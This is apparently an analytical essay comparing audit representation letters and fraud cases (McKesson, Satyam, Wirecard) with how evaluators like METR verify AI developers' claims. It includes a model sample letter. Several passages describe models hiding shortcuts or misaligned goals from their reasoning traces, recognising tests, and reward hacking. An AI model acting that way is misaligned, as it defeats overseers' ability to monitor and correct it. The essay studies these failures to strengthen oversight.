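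A company can also test its own chain of sub-certificates. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) propose that AI developers set up an internal audit team that reports to the board and has access to internal information. The team could examine the models, the systems around them, and how the company makes decisions. It could check, for instance, whether an engineer who signed a statement about reward code had searched the code. Gomez and colleagues offer a design, without results from a company that has tried it. They also warn that findings about models go out of date fastest, and cite an estimate that major releases come about every 110 days. If a developer reused the previous model's sub-certificates, it would soon be signing statements about a model nobody had checked.

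### Faults in real letters

ICAEW's *Letters of representation* (May 2026), by the trainer Peter Herbert and the risk adviser Karen Eckstein, describes faults found in reviews of audit files. It gives no figures, so readers can't tell how common each fault is. Most are failures of routine, which may be why they persist even though the profession has a detailed standard on the subject.

The letter is often out of date by the time the auditor signs the report, because management signs it for an expected completion date and the audit then overruns. Sometimes the letter is missing from the file because it is still in someone's inbox, and the firm then struggles to show that anyone read it before signing. In other cases, the finance director is the only board member involved in approving the letter. Herbert and Eckstein think that approval by the whole board is generally better, but that many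 firms are too rushed at the end of an audit to get it.

Reviewers also find ambiguous wording, important omissions and old templates. Auditors defending negligence claims sometimes say they relied on something a director told them, but it turns out that the letter doesn't mention it. The article recommends rereading the draft to check whether it omits any significant matter from the audit or includes anything irrelevant. A long list of routine statements about assets can make the important ones easy to miss, as ICAEW's older helpsheet also warns.

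AI evaluators have met some of the same problems. METR (2026) published separate reviews of two versions of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, one dated 11 February and one it received on 3 March. It promised another review if the updated public version changed in ways that materially affected its opinions. This was a careful way to handle a document that was still changing. Anthropic's next general risk report, published on 14 August 2026, had a coverage date of 15 July, so an executive could have signed it truthfully on publication day without mentioning anything from the previous month.

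METR's November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, contains several ambiguities. METR published a table that sets its key assumptions beside summaries of OpenAI's assertions, which it said it had not verified and was assuming were true. According to the table, there was no "direct" training pressure to hide misaligned reasoning, and no known evidence that would "directly" contradict METR's "core" results. A developer could give both assurances while knowing of indirect pressure and of evidence against a secondary result. One entry concerns the reasoning traces of GPT-5, an earlier model. That may only be an error in the summary, and METR received more detail than it published, but a reader of the table can't tell how precise OpenAI's original answers were.

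### A sample letter for a frontier model

Suppose a fictional developer called Halden has asked an outside evaluator to assess its new model, Halden-4. The evaluator tests the model from 1 to 26 March and dates its report 9 April. Halden then checks the text for trade secrets, and the evaluator publishes on 20 April. Halden's letter, also dated 9 April, opens by naming the people its signatories questioned and the records they inspected. It then makes eight statements:

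1. You tested the checkpoint whose hash appears in Schedule A, with the settings, tools and safety filters listed there. We will release that checkpoint. Schedule A lists every difference between what you tested and what customers will get.
2. We searched the reward code, the inputs to every grader and the logs for every stage of training. No reward, penalty, filter or human rating depended on the content of the model's reasoning traces, except in the cases that Schedule B counts and describes. Schedule B includes accidents.
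3. Schedule C lists everything we did that reduced the model's abilities in biology, cybersecurity, AI research or autonomous work, including removing material from the training data. It also lists any reduction we found but did not intend. Where we could undo a reduction, we gave you a version without it.
4. Schedule D gives our highest score on each kind of task in your evaluation, and the prompts, tools, settings and token budget that produced it. It covers results from every team at Halden, including methods that are experimental or too expensive to sell.
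5. Schedule E lists every test result, incident, staff concern or unexplained behaviour we know of that could reasonably count against a conclusion in your draft of 2 April. It includes results we think are mistaken, with our reasons.
6. Our staff began using a version of this model on 12 January. Schedule F lists every setting in which it can change code, training runs, evaluations or security controls, and which of those actions a person must approve first. It also names every more capable model in use at Halden.
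7. We have given you all the information, access and interviews that we promised in our agreement of 10 February, and everything else we know of that could change your conclusions. This letter or its schedules repeat every spoken answer you told us you rely on. Schedule G describes what we withheld, redacted, lost or failed to record, and why.
8. Until you publish, we will tell you within one working day if we learn that any statement here was wrong or has become wrong. On the day of publication we will confirm in writing that nothing has changed, or list what has.

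The hash in the first clause is a short code calculated from the model's files, and it would almost certainly change if anyone altered them. A product name can't identify a model that precisely. OpenAI defines a tested configuration as the exact system and test conditions "beyond the model name", and recommends that evaluators report the reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had access to both the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, so a statement about "the model" could have referred to either.

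Halden may qualify the third and fifth clauses with "to the best of our knowledge and belief", because they depend on what its staff have noticed. It may not qualify the eighth, which is a promise the company can decide to keep. The qualification fits only part of the second clause, because the signatories know whether they ordered a search but can only believe that it found everything.

A weak version of the second clause would read: "To the best of our knowledge, we did not directly train the model's reasoning traces." An honest research lead could sign that without checking any records. The word "directly" also leaves out cases where a grader is supposed to score only the final answer but can also see the reasoning. This happened at Anthropic, which reported in its alignment risk update for Claude Mythos that a technical error had exposed about 8% of reasoning traces to the reward function.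 The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. It went unnoticed for a long time, during which Anthropic's staff could have signed the weak version in good faith.

The strong version might also have been wrong, since a search can miss cases. But with it, Halden would be stating that it had searched, and the evaluator could ask to see the search or repeat part of it. Halden would also have to count the affected cases, and an evaluator should react very differently to 0.01% of traces than to 8%.

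The fourth clause also has a weak version: "We have shared all techniques known to drastically improve the model's performance." OpenAI's assurance about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, as METR summarised it, was close to this. A technique that raises the success rate from 40% to 50% is arguably not drastic, so a developer could withhold three such techniques even if together they took the model past a danger threshold. It is also unclear who has to know about a technique for it to count as "known". The strong version gives the evaluator a score to compare with its own. If Halden's best score is 70% and the evaluator reached 45%, the evaluator can tell it has missed something without having to decide what counts as a drastic improvement.

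The strong version also covers the best setup for each kind of task, because a developer's recommended setup may be poor for some of them. METR estimated the length of task that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could complete half the time. It was less than an hour in OpenAI's own Codex and about 2 hours 40 minutes in METR's usual setup. The two sets of tasks were not identical, but METR thought Codex would also do worse in a direct comparison.

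The third clause avoids the phrase "artificially suppressed", which appears in METR's summary of OpenAI's assurances. Staff who removed virology papers from the training data might not think they had artificially suppressed anything, since the model never had the ability. The evaluator still needs to know about the removal, because someone could later train the model on those papers.

The fifth clause has no materiality threshold, for the same reason that auditors allow none for fraud by managers. It requires the evaluator to show its draft conclusions to the developer, who can then argue with them. METR has taken that risk at least once, since Sato mentions an interim report that METR shared with OpenAI during the GPT-5 evaluation. The evaluator can reduce this risk by keeping the earlier draft and recording what changed.

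The sixth clause covers more capable models in internal use, which METR's checklist leaves out. Anthropic's most capable model in mid-July 2026 was for internal use only, according to its August risk report. In its forecast for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had been using similarly capable models internally for some time before the release. A dated statement from OpenAI could have spared METR from guessing. In the same clause, the developer also states which actions a person must approve, because "some human oversight", the phrase in METR's summary, could mean checking a dashboard once a week. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, lists an incident from Anthropic's August report in which unrestricted, unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources.

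The duty to update has a small precedent. In a template letter from Britain's Institute of Financial Accountants (IFA), a company director promises to tell the accountant about later events or discoveries that may require changes to the accounts. The template is for preparing a very small company's accounts, not for an audit. Halden's promise has to last until publication, because the developer's own review can delay a finished report. For example, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before it appeared.

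### Who should sign for the developer

Three people should sign Halden's letter. Each answers for particular clauses, and the chief executive also answers for the whole.

| Signatory | Clauses | What they can know | What they may not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research lead | 1–4 | Which checkpoint the evaluator tested, how the company trained it, and the best internal scores | Bugs nobody has found; what other departments do with the model |
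| Safety lead | 5, and the safeguards in 1 and 6 | Test results, reported incidents, and what the monitoring covers | Incidents the monitoring missed; training decisions that nobody passed on |
| Chief executive | 6–8 | Which models exist, who may use them, and what the company decided to withhold | Almost anything about the code, except through the other two |

The chief executive should sign the completeness clause, even though she knows the least about the model, because the signer needs authority over every department. A safety lead can't promise that the product team has handed over its records, but the chief executive can order the team to do so and delay the release if it doesn't. The board should approve the letter before she signs, because ICAEW found fault with letters that only the finance director had seen.

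Well-chosen signatories can all be wrong about the same thing. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters meant to catch dangerous requests. If asked about the filters in the sixth month, a sincere safety lead would presumably have vouched for them. More signatures would not have revealed the gap, but testing the filters with a few planted requests might have.

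The research lead has a different weakness, because she is vouching for her own team's work and probably wants the model released. Halden should therefore attach a signed memorandum from the engineer who searched the reward code, as ICAEW suggests for complex financial instruments. It should state which repositories and training stages the engineer searched, what she searched for, and what she couldn't open. The evaluator should be able to question the engineer without the research lead present.

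## Three audits in which management's word stood in for evidence

A signatory can be wrong about the facts even if she is honest, and if she is dishonest she may also have forged documents to support her claims. Executives at McKesson & Robbins, Satyam and Wirecard reported very large assets that did not exist. In all three cases someone outside the fraud knew the truth, but the auditors either didn't ask that person or let the company handle the inquiry.

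### What an audit promises to find

Auditors who miss a fraud usually say that an audit gives only reasonable assurance, which is high confidence, but not certainty, that the accounts contain no material misstatement. Auditors test samples, normally accept documents that look genuine, and have limited time. Many shareholders still take a clean audit report to mean there is no fraud. Accountants use the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what the public expects of audits and what auditors promise.

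The defence dates back to at least 1939, when the American Institute of Accountants, the forerunner of the AICPA, adopted the position that opens its *Statements on auditing procedure, no. 1-24* (1948). It held that an auditor is not "an insurer or guarantor" and may rely on the integrity of the client's organisation unless something arouses suspicion. Ruling out all dishonesty would require examining every transaction, which would cost most businesses far more than it was worth.

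Brian Bushee, an accounting professor at Wharton, went further in an article that Knowledge at Wharton published soon after the Satyam fraud was exposed. He argued that an auditor cannot detect a fraud if management wants to commit one, and compared such frauds to the occasional plane crash. Russell Palmer, a former managing partner of the audit firm Touche Ross, agreed that collusion is extremely hard to detect. His example was a company that sells an asset and secretly promises in a letter to buy it back a year later. The auditor can review the sale and never learn that the letter exists. But Palmer thought cash was easy to verify, because an auditor can count it or ask the bank.

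His two examples suggest that the defence is strong when the only proof of the fraud is a document the conspirators keep to themselves, but weak when a bank or customer outside the conspiracy knows the truth and would answer an auditor's letter.

### McKesson & Robbins and the drugs in Canada

McKesson & Robbins, an American drug company listed on the New York Stock Exchange, reported assets of more than $87 million for 1937. About $19 million of those assets did not exist: $10 million of inventory, $9 million that customers supposedly owed, and $75,000 in cash. These figures come from the December 1940 findings of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, in a collection of its accounting releases (SEC, 1968).

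McKesson's president, F. Donald Coster, was really Philip Musica, who had earlier convictions for commercial fraud. Two of his brothers worked at the company under false names, one as assistant treasurer and the other as head of shipping, receiving and warehousing. A third brother ran dummy firms outside the company. On paper, McKesson bought crude drugs from five Canadian suppliers, who kept them in their own warehouses. A sales agency, W. W. Smith & Company, sold the drugs abroad, and a Montreal banking firm, Manning & Company, handled the payments. All seven firms were inventions or fronts. The foreign customers were real companies, but they had not done this kind of business with McKesson.

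In the early years, McKesson also paid out about $24.8 million in real money for drugs that didn't exist, and all but $2.9 million came back disguised as customers' payments or transfers from Manning. An auditor checking whether customers paid their bills would have found many apparent payments.

The auditor, Price, Waterhouse & Co., relied on documents instead of inspecting the drugs. According to the American Institute of Accountants (1939), which summarised the testimony for its members while the hearings were still going on, two or more responsible officials had signed certificates covering the quantity and condition of the stock, and a note on the balance sheet disclosed this. These certificates served much the same purpose as a modern written representation. The auditors also compared the stock sheets with the company's own stock records and checked the prices against invoices and trade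 journals, which could show what a pound of a drug was worth but not whether McKesson had any.

However, the auditors had more than management's word. From 1935, when the drugs were supposedly in Canada, the auditors received forged confirmations of the quantities by post, sent directly to their offices in the names of the five suppliers. The monthly statements from Manning were also forged, and so, apparently, was a Dun & Bradstreet credit report on W. W. Smith's parent company.

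The auditors never wrote to the customers. They suggested it to Coster, who asked them not to, and they decided it was unnecessary. The foreign accounts seemed to be in excellent condition, and W. W. Smith had guaranteed McKesson against losses of up to $900,000. The guarantee covered about a tenth of the invented debts, and W. W. Smith was part of the fraud. According to *McKesson & Robbins* (Baxter, 1999), Price Waterhouse had agreed not to inspect the stock or contact the debtors when it accepted the audit in 1924.

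The 1937 audit took 21,000 hours, and the auditors spent something like 600 of them on the two units that Coster ran directly. They spent the other 97% or so on the rest of the company, mostly wholesale houses, which had roughly 70% of the assets and no part in the fraud. Coster had made sure that the crude drug department's paperwork was excellent. TIME's *ACCOUNTING* reported that when the truth about the department came out, a Price Waterhouse man called it "the best-run department in the business".

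The fraud surfaced in December 1938, after the company's treasurer, Julian Thompson, started looking into the crude drug business. He learned that Dun & Bradstreet had not written the credit reports. By then, Price Waterhouse had audited Coster's companies for 14 years.

Price Waterhouse argued that nobody can expect this kind of audit to uncover a conspiracy led by the president, and that such conspiracies are too rare to justify the cost of guarding against them. The SEC agreed that the firm's procedures had substantially matched what the profession considered mandatory. It also agreed that checking every transaction would probably have achieved little, because the same staff would have looked at more forged paper. But it thought auditors should detect gross overstatements of assets, with or without collusion. It blamed Price Waterhouse's lack of vigilance in doing the work and the absence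 of outside checks.

The SEC was right about the customers' debts. More than 700 balances from crude drug sales were open at the end of 1937, and letters to even a few of those customers would probably have brought puzzled replies. The auditors have a stronger defence for the stock after 1934, since they did get written answers from what looked like independent suppliers. The SEC responded that auditors who know an agent only through one client must establish the agent's reliability by completely independent methods. It also noted that Price Waterhouse hadn't questioned the employees who supposedly counted the stock.

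The profession changed its rules before the SEC had finished its report. In 1939, the American Institute of Accountants made it generally accepted procedure for auditors to attend the client's stock count and to confirm debts by writing directly to the debtors, wherever these steps were practicable and the amounts were significant. The institute said the stock work was meant to check whether management's representations were credible. The SEC endorsed the new rules and decided not to write its own.

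The stock rule would have caught the fraud before 1935, when the drugs were supposedly in Connecticut and an auditor at the count would have found none. It might not have caught the later version, because the 1939 rule accepted written confirmation for goods held by an outside custodian, with supplementary inquiries if the amount was significant. McKesson's auditors already had such confirmations, so detection would have depended on the inquiries. The rule on debts looks much more useful here.

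The SEC also wanted a committee of directors who weren't company officers to nominate the auditor, and shareholders to elect it. Coster or his comptroller had appointed Price Waterhouse each year by letter, and most directors had never seen the terms.

The institute removed from its standard audit report the statement that the auditor had "obtained information and explanations" from the company's officers and employees. It argued that every auditor does this and that the statement misled people about how much auditors relied on these explanations. That may be true, but the change made audits less transparent, because readers could at least learn from the statement that some of the evidence was the company's own word.

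### How an external confirmation works

An external confirmation is a reply that a third party sends directly to the auditor about a balance or other fact. Its value depends mostly on who handles the letters.

The auditor chooses which accounts to confirm and checks that the address belongs to the bank or customer. Management may prepare or authorise the request, since a bank will usually want its customer's consent before disclosing anything. The auditor then sends the request, with instructions to reply directly to the auditor's office. If no reply comes, the auditor asks again, and turns to other evidence only if that fails too. If the reply differs from the company's books, the auditor has to find out why.

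The Indian standard that applied to Satyam's audits, AAS 30, required all of this. The *Order under Sections 11(1), 11(4) and 11B* from the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the country's markets regulator, is the most detailed public account of how the auditors departed from it. Under the standard, as quoted in the order, control matters because someone may intercept and alter a request or a reply. Auditors should also consider whether a reply came from the purported sender, which may mean telephoning to check.

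If management sends the auditor's request to a bank or receives the reply, it can throw away the request or replace the reply. The replacement is management's own statement on the bank's letterhead, but the auditor will probably file it as outside evidence.

Even a properly handled confirmation is reliable only if the third party is real, keeps its own records and has no reason to lie. McKesson's suppliers met none of these conditions. No such third party exists for most of what an AI developer tells an evaluator.

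The PCAOB's standard AS 2310 made American rules on cash stricter for fiscal years ending on or after 15 June 2025. Auditors must now confirm cash held by third parties or get reliable evidence by directly accessing information that a knowledgeable outside source maintains, so screenshots from the client would not be enough.

### Satyam and the two sets of bank letters

Satyam Computer Services was an Indian outsourcing company whose securities also traded in New York. On 7 January 2009 its chairman, B. Ramalinga Raju, confessed in an email to SEBI that 5,040 crore of the 5,361 crore rupees of cash and bank balances in the company's books at the end of September 2008 did not exist. A crore is ten million, and the fictitious balance was equivalent to more than $1 billion. Satyam had reported an operating margin of 24% for the latest quarter, but Raju said it was actually 3%.

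The cash Satyam reported came from years of false sales. According to the SEC, former senior managers created more than 6,000 phony invoices, and employees made bogus bank statements to show that customers had paid them. SEBI's investigators counted 7,561 fake invoices in the billing system, 6,603 of which reached the accounting software. Satyam had to record the false payments as money in the bank, so its false bank balance grew along with its false profits.

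The banks could have exposed this at any time. Satyam's main current account was at the New York branch of Bank of Baroda. At the end of September 2008, the books showed about 1,783 crore rupees in it, but the real balance was about 51 crore. The bank told SEBI that it had never received a confirmation request from the auditor, Price Waterhouse, one of PwC's Indian affiliates. SEBI found evidence of confirmations for only 12 of 34 quarters, and these were photocopies of emails sent through Satyam.

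Satyam claimed to have 3,318 crore rupees in fixed deposits at five banks, of which only about 10 crore was real. A manager at Price Waterhouse signed the confirmation requests, and Satyam sent them out with its own covering letter. Some banks replied directly to the auditor with the true figures. Satyam then gave the auditor other letters, apparently from the same banks, with much larger figures.

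For September 2008, BNP Paribas directly confirmed a balance of 8.64 crore rupees, while a letter that came through Satyam gave 468 crore. Price Waterhouse added the two figures, and the total, 476.64 crore, matched the books. It said it had taken the letters to be about deposits at different branches of the same bank. SEBI replied that the firm had never received direct letters from more than one branch of a bank. The letters from Satyam also gave a single total and no account numbers, although the company supposedly had more than 20 deposits at each bank. One of them, in the name of ICICI, didn't mention Satyam.

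Similar discrepancies had appeared earlier. A New York Times report on the SEC's order, reposted by TaxGuru, gives two examples. BNP Paribas told the auditors that Satyam had $11.2 million at the end of March 2007, while the company claimed $108.6 million. A year later, Citibank reported $330,172, while Satyam claimed $152.9 million. The auditors didn't follow up on either discrepancy. During the 2008 audit, a partner from a PwC firm in another country warned the team that its cash confirmation procedures looked substantially deficient, but the team did nothing to correct them. The SEC thought that acting on the warning could have exposed the fraud that summer.

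The fraud surfaced a few months later without the auditor's help. In December 2008, Satyam tried to take over companies that belonged to Raju's family, and the deal collapsed. Satyam then hired the investment bank DSP Merrill Lynch to look at its options. On the day Raju confessed, Merrill Lynch told SEBI that it had ended the engagement because of material accounting irregularities. Knowledge at Wharton pointed out that the bank had needed only days to find them.

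American regulators settled with five of the Indian firms in April 2011. The PCAOB (2011) found that two of them had relied on Satyam's management to send the confirmation requests and return the supposed replies, contrary to their own audit plan, and fined those two $1.5 million. The SEC (2011) fined the five firms $6 million and Satyam $10 million. It found that the problem went well beyond Satyam, because staff throughout the Indian firms "routinely relinquished control" of cash confirmations to their clients. The audit firms had to revise their procedures, retrain staff and accept an independent monitor, and they could not take on new American clients for six months.

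Price Waterhouse argued in its defence that an auditor is not a detective and that nothing about this carefully planned fraud had aroused suspicion. It also argued that Satyam's very good reputation for corporate governance gave the auditors every reason to believe its representations. The firm had already written to Satyam's new board, six days after the confession, that it had relied on management's "verbal and written representations", among other things.

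The defence fails Palmer's test, because the banks knew the truth and some of them had told the auditor. Price Waterhouse's manual warned that a client might withhold or manipulate confirmations if the auditor didn't control them. SEBI accepted that there was no conclusive evidence that the auditors had known about a separate set of accurate daily bank statements, and no evidence that they could have checked the balances through internet banking. But it treated writing to the bank as a basic duty, required whether or not anything looks suspicious.

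SEBI also banned the firm from auditing listed companies for two years. An appeal tribunal quashed the ban in 2019 and found no evidence of collusion (Outlook Business, *SAT Gives Major Relief To PwC In Satyam Computers' Audit Case*, 2019). The Supreme Court later stayed the tribunal's view that SEBI lacked the power to impose the ban (Modak, *PwC-Satyam case*). The tribunal's finding on collusion doesn't show the audit was sound, because auditors who had no part in the fraud could still have done the confirmations badly.

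In the firm's defence, Bushee pointed out that it is hard to approach a company's bankers without its consent, and that 99 times out of 100 an auditor who seems to suspect fraud will only antagonise an honest client. This is probably why many auditors end up letting the client post the letters. It is also a good argument for a fixed rule, since a finance director can hardly take offence at something the auditor does with every client.

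### Wirecard and the trustee

Wirecard, a German payments company in the DAX index of the country's largest listed companies, claimed to hold €1.9 billion in trustee accounts in Asia, about a quarter of its balance sheet. The money supposedly came from payments that partner companies processed in countries where Wirecard had no licence. Because the accounts were in a trustee's name, the trustee stood between the auditor, EY, and any bank.

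For several years the accounts were supposedly at OCBC, a bank in Singapore. The Financial Times reported in June 2020 that EY had failed to get confirmation directly from OCBC for 2016 to 2018 and had relied instead on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard.

After press allegations of false accounting, Wirecard's supervisory board hired another audit firm, KPMG, to investigate. KPMG reported in April 2020 that it could not verify the revenue from the partner companies or the trustee balances behind it. By then Wirecard had a new trustee, and the money was supposedly at two banks in the Philippines. When EY checked with those banks, they disowned the documents bearing their names. On 18 June Wirecard announced that EY could not obtain sufficient evidence for the €1.9 billion. Four days later it admitted that the money probably didn't exist, and within the week it filed for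 insolvency.

Germany's audit regulator, APAS, ruled in 2023 that EY had breached its professional duties in its audits of Wirecard for 2016 to 2018. It fined the firm €500,000, barred it for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest companies, and fined five individual auditors. The German parliament had passed a law in 2021 that made companies change auditors more often, raised the limits on auditors' liability and gave the financial regulator more power to investigate accounts. Investors and Wirecard's insolvency administrator have sued EY.

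EY described the fraud as elaborate, with several parties in different countries colluding to deceive investors and the auditor, and argued that even very robust procedures may not uncover such a fraud. This defence has some merit, because a trustee's confirmation looks like independent evidence and the people behind it were prepared to forge more. But the fraud depended on nobody getting a direct answer from a real bank. It lasted only days after the Philippine banks answered, and EY could have asked OCBC the same question years earlier. EY deserves some credit for refusing to sign the final set of accounts.

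### How much the letter was to blame

None of these auditors relied on a signed letter alone. They also had large numbers of documents attributed to third parties, many of them forged, as the table shows.

| Company | What management itself vouched for | Papers in outsiders' names | Who could have exposed the fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKesson & Robbins | Signed certificates on the quantity and condition of stock | Forged supplier confirmations, bank statements, contracts and a credit report | The foreign customers |
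| Satyam | Oral and written representations; its own books and bank reconciliations | Forged bank statements, deposit receipts and confirmations, delivered by the company | The banks |
| Wirecard | Explanations and screenshots | The trustee's confirmations and forged bank documents | The bank where the trustee supposedly held the account |

McKesson is the only case in which management's signed statements clearly replaced a check. The auditors had certificates for the inventory but did not inspect it. The balance sheet note probably made this worse, because readers may have taken the officials' certification as extra assurance. Two of the senior people who dealt with the drugs were Coster's brothers.

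At Satyam the more serious failure was in the bank confirmations. The American regulators' announcements concentrate on them and don't mention a representation letter. An auditor who followed ISA 580 perfectly but let Satyam mail the bank confirmation requests would still have missed the fraud. Better wording in the representation letter would not have helped, since managers willing to forge bank statements would also sign a false letter.

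The audit file can also be misleading. According to The Progressive Accountant's summary of the SEC's case, the Satyam audit team put a back-dated management letter and debtor confirmation requests into the 2007 records when the PCAOB announced an inspection. A management letter is normally the auditor's letter to the company about weaknesses in its controls, so this was probably not the representation letter. But an inspector who only checked that the right documents were in the file might have been satisfied.

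Forgery is a partial excuse, because auditors aren't experts in authenticating documents. One of the partners on the Satyam audit submitted a handwriting expert's report to argue that the signatures on the Bank of Baroda letters matched those on letters the bank had sent to SEBI. But SEBI cared less about whether the letters were forged than about whether Price Waterhouse had taken the basic steps that would have exposed the fraud. That seems right, because even a forger who can copy a signature can't easily control what the real bank says when an auditor writes to it.

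The McKesson suppliers are the exception, since the auditors did receive those confirmations directly. The auditors' mistake was failing to find out who the suppliers were. Wirecard's trustee posed a similar problem, and so might any expert or contractor whom an auditor knows only through the client.

### Warning signs the cases share

The clearest warning sign was that someone with an interest in the answer controlled the auditor's contact with the outsider who knew it. Coster asked the auditors not to write to customers, Satyam mailed the bank letters itself, and Wirecard's trustee supplied the account records. An auditor can notice this during the audit and easily test it by asking for direct contact. An honest company may also object, perhaps because it doesn't want to bother its customers, but the objection is still a reason to look for other strong evidence.

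The invented assets were also supposedly held in places the auditors rarely dealt with, and a few senior people controlled the paperwork. McKesson's drugs were said to be in Canadian warehouses under the president's own division. SEBI's investigators alleged that Satyam's false monthly bank statements reached the accounts department by internal courier from the chairman's office, while the accurate daily ones came by email.

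The paper records were suspiciously tidy. McKesson's foreign drug business had no bad debts and gave customers no allowances, which is odd with sales of $18 million a year. When the auditors added up the amounts in Satyam's letters, the total matched its books to the last decimal place. Clean records are usually a good sign, so auditors can't treat them all as evidence of fraud, but they can ask whether a real business would have records this clean.

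Sometimes the reported asset made little commercial sense. Satyam appeared to keep huge sums in current accounts that paid no interest. An analyst at Kotak Securities had asked about its investments on a call about the September 2008 results. Wirecard borrowed heavily while reporting large amounts of cash.

The auditors came across contradictory evidence and found harmless explanations for it. The SEC conceded that Price Waterhouse could have explained away many of the oddities at McKesson one at a time, but thought their number and repetition should have alerted the firm. Familiarity may have made the explanations easier to accept. By the end, the auditors had worked with Coster for 14 years, with Satyam for more than eight, and with Wirecard for about ten.

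The auditors at McKesson and Satyam also did their most thorough checking where the risk was lowest. At McKesson, they spent nearly all of their hours on the honest wholesale houses. At Satyam, Price Waterhouse in India wrote directly to some banks where the company had little or no money, but not to the New York branch that supposedly held about three-quarters of Satyam's current-account balances.

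## Checking a developer's representations

An AI evaluator who doubts a developer's answer usually can't confirm it with an outside party, as an auditor can with a bank, because the people who know how the company trained its model are its own employees and the company keeps the records. The evaluator can ask someone at the company to look again, ask several people separately, or go through the records itself. METR mostly asked questions when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report in 2025, and spent far longer on the records when it returned in 2026.

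### The answer Anthropic had to correct

Anthropic wrote the 2025 report as practice for obligations it might take on later, and published it with two reviews, one by an internal team and one by METR. METR started on 20 August, when a few of its staff received a draft of the report with the proposed redactions. They also saw the draft internal review, samples of data from Anthropic's alignment tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 was below Anthropic's threshold for dangerous autonomy. They could question Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel and had permission to talk to Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, about an early version of the model that Apollo had tested.

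Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, that it could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and that it probably had no dangerous goals that persisted across conversations. Part of the evidence came from reading the model's reasoning traces, so METR's checklist included a question about whether training had put pressure on those traces.

Anthropic answered that the training pressure on the traces was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible. The first answer apparently came from miscommunication inside the company. Anthropic revised parts of the risk report and later explained, in the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, how it had dealt with such pressure in Opus 4 and two newer models.

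The correction didn't change METR's view that the risk was low, but it did affect the reasoning behind it. METR rated three of its remaining disagreements with Anthropic as significant, and two of them drew on the possibility that training had taught Opus 4 to conceal things. The model might have learned to leave misaligned goals out of its traces. It might also have learned to recognise tests without writing about them, which would make good test results less reassuring.

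METR had no evidence of its own that the first answer was wrong, but it asked a follow-up question. Someone at Anthropic then checked and reported a result that weakened the company's case. That reflects well on Anthropic's honesty, but the same question would have achieved nothing at a company that didn't check, or that checked and kept the result to itself. The word "negligible" probably didn't help either, because a manager can use it without measuring anything, whereas she would need a count to write "0.2% of training episodes".

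METR followed up on other answers with less success. It asked how Anthropic knew that its automated monitors were accurate, and Anthropic shared some evidence. METR considered testing the monitors on MALT, its own dataset of model behaviour, but dropped the idea because the behaviour in MALT didn't closely match what the monitors were meant to detect. It also asked how Anthropic had estimated the growth in effective compute between models. Anthropic eventually explained more of its method and said whether Opus 4's final score on a coding benchmark fitted a projection from early in its reinforcement learning. Comparing the score with the projection is like an auditor checking whether a year's sales fit the trend of earlier months. The check can expose a figure that is far out of line, but it can't show that a figure is right.

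The process also improved the report. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 and 9. METR's current proposal for assessing risk from internal AI systems includes the question of whether training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment, so developers will probably be asked it again.

### Asking the staff

METR used three other checks, all of which depended on employees knowing something that the official answers left out.

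METR asked Anthropic to let employees read the completed checklist. An engineer who sees a false statement about her own work can then object, even if whoever wrote the answer never thought to consult her. Lying deliberately also becomes riskier, because the lie stays hidden only if everyone who recognises it keeps quiet. But most employees have no reason to read a technical questionnaire that nobody asked them about, and some who spot a mistake will assume that a colleague knows better. METR did not report how many people read the answers or whether anyone objected.

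After seeing the answers, METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers with relevant knowledge, and METR could contact the volunteers and other employees privately to arrange one-to-one interviews. METR had completed only one interview when it published, and that employee's beliefs were not substantially inconsistent with Anthropic's answers.

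One interview is very weak evidence. If one in ten of the relevant staff knows of a problem and would mention it if asked, an interview with one randomly chosen employee has a 10% chance of finding it, and fifteen interviews have a 79% chance. If the share is one in a hundred, fifteen interviews have only a 14% chance. Volunteers aren't a random sample, since an employee with something awkward to say may not answer a company-wide call, so it would be better for the evaluator to choose names from an organisation chart.

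These two checks conflict, because anyone who reads the checklist will have the company's answers in mind when METR interviews them. An evaluator who wants to use both should finish the interviews before the developer shows the answers to its staff.

Finally, METR asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the documents behind it, such as the Opus 4 system card. Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policies covered the risk report, and that it had received no reports of noncompliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, that related to sabotage risks or safeguards. This answer is a little narrower than the question, because an employee might have complained that a paragraph was misleading without alleging a breach of the policy, or might have gone to a journalist instead. The reply was also another of the company's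 statements about itself, though a complaint that turned up later would embarrass Anthropic.

The checks were reasonable for a first attempt. They offered some protection against a careless answer or a lie that many employees could recognise, much less against a few senior people agreeing on a false story, and none against a mistake that nobody at the company had noticed.

### When nobody at the company knows

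*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a mistake of this kind at Google. During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but that did not mean it was taking fewer, because the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

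Suppose an evaluator had asked Google, before anyone found the error, to confirm that no penalty affected the reasoning traces. A research lead who knew the company's policy could have signed that statement in good faith, even though it was false. If the evaluator had then read some traces, it would have found fewer mentions of shortcuts because of the penalty, and might have counted that in Google's favour.

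To find the problem, the evaluator would have had to read the code that applied the penalty and see which text it received, or compare what the model did with what it wrote in its trace. If a model is supposed to write a sorting program and instead copies the expected output into its answer, the copying is visible in the code whether or not the trace mentions it. Interviews wouldn't have helped, since everyone would have described the same policy. Asking about whistleblowing wouldn't have helped either, because nobody knew there was anything to report.

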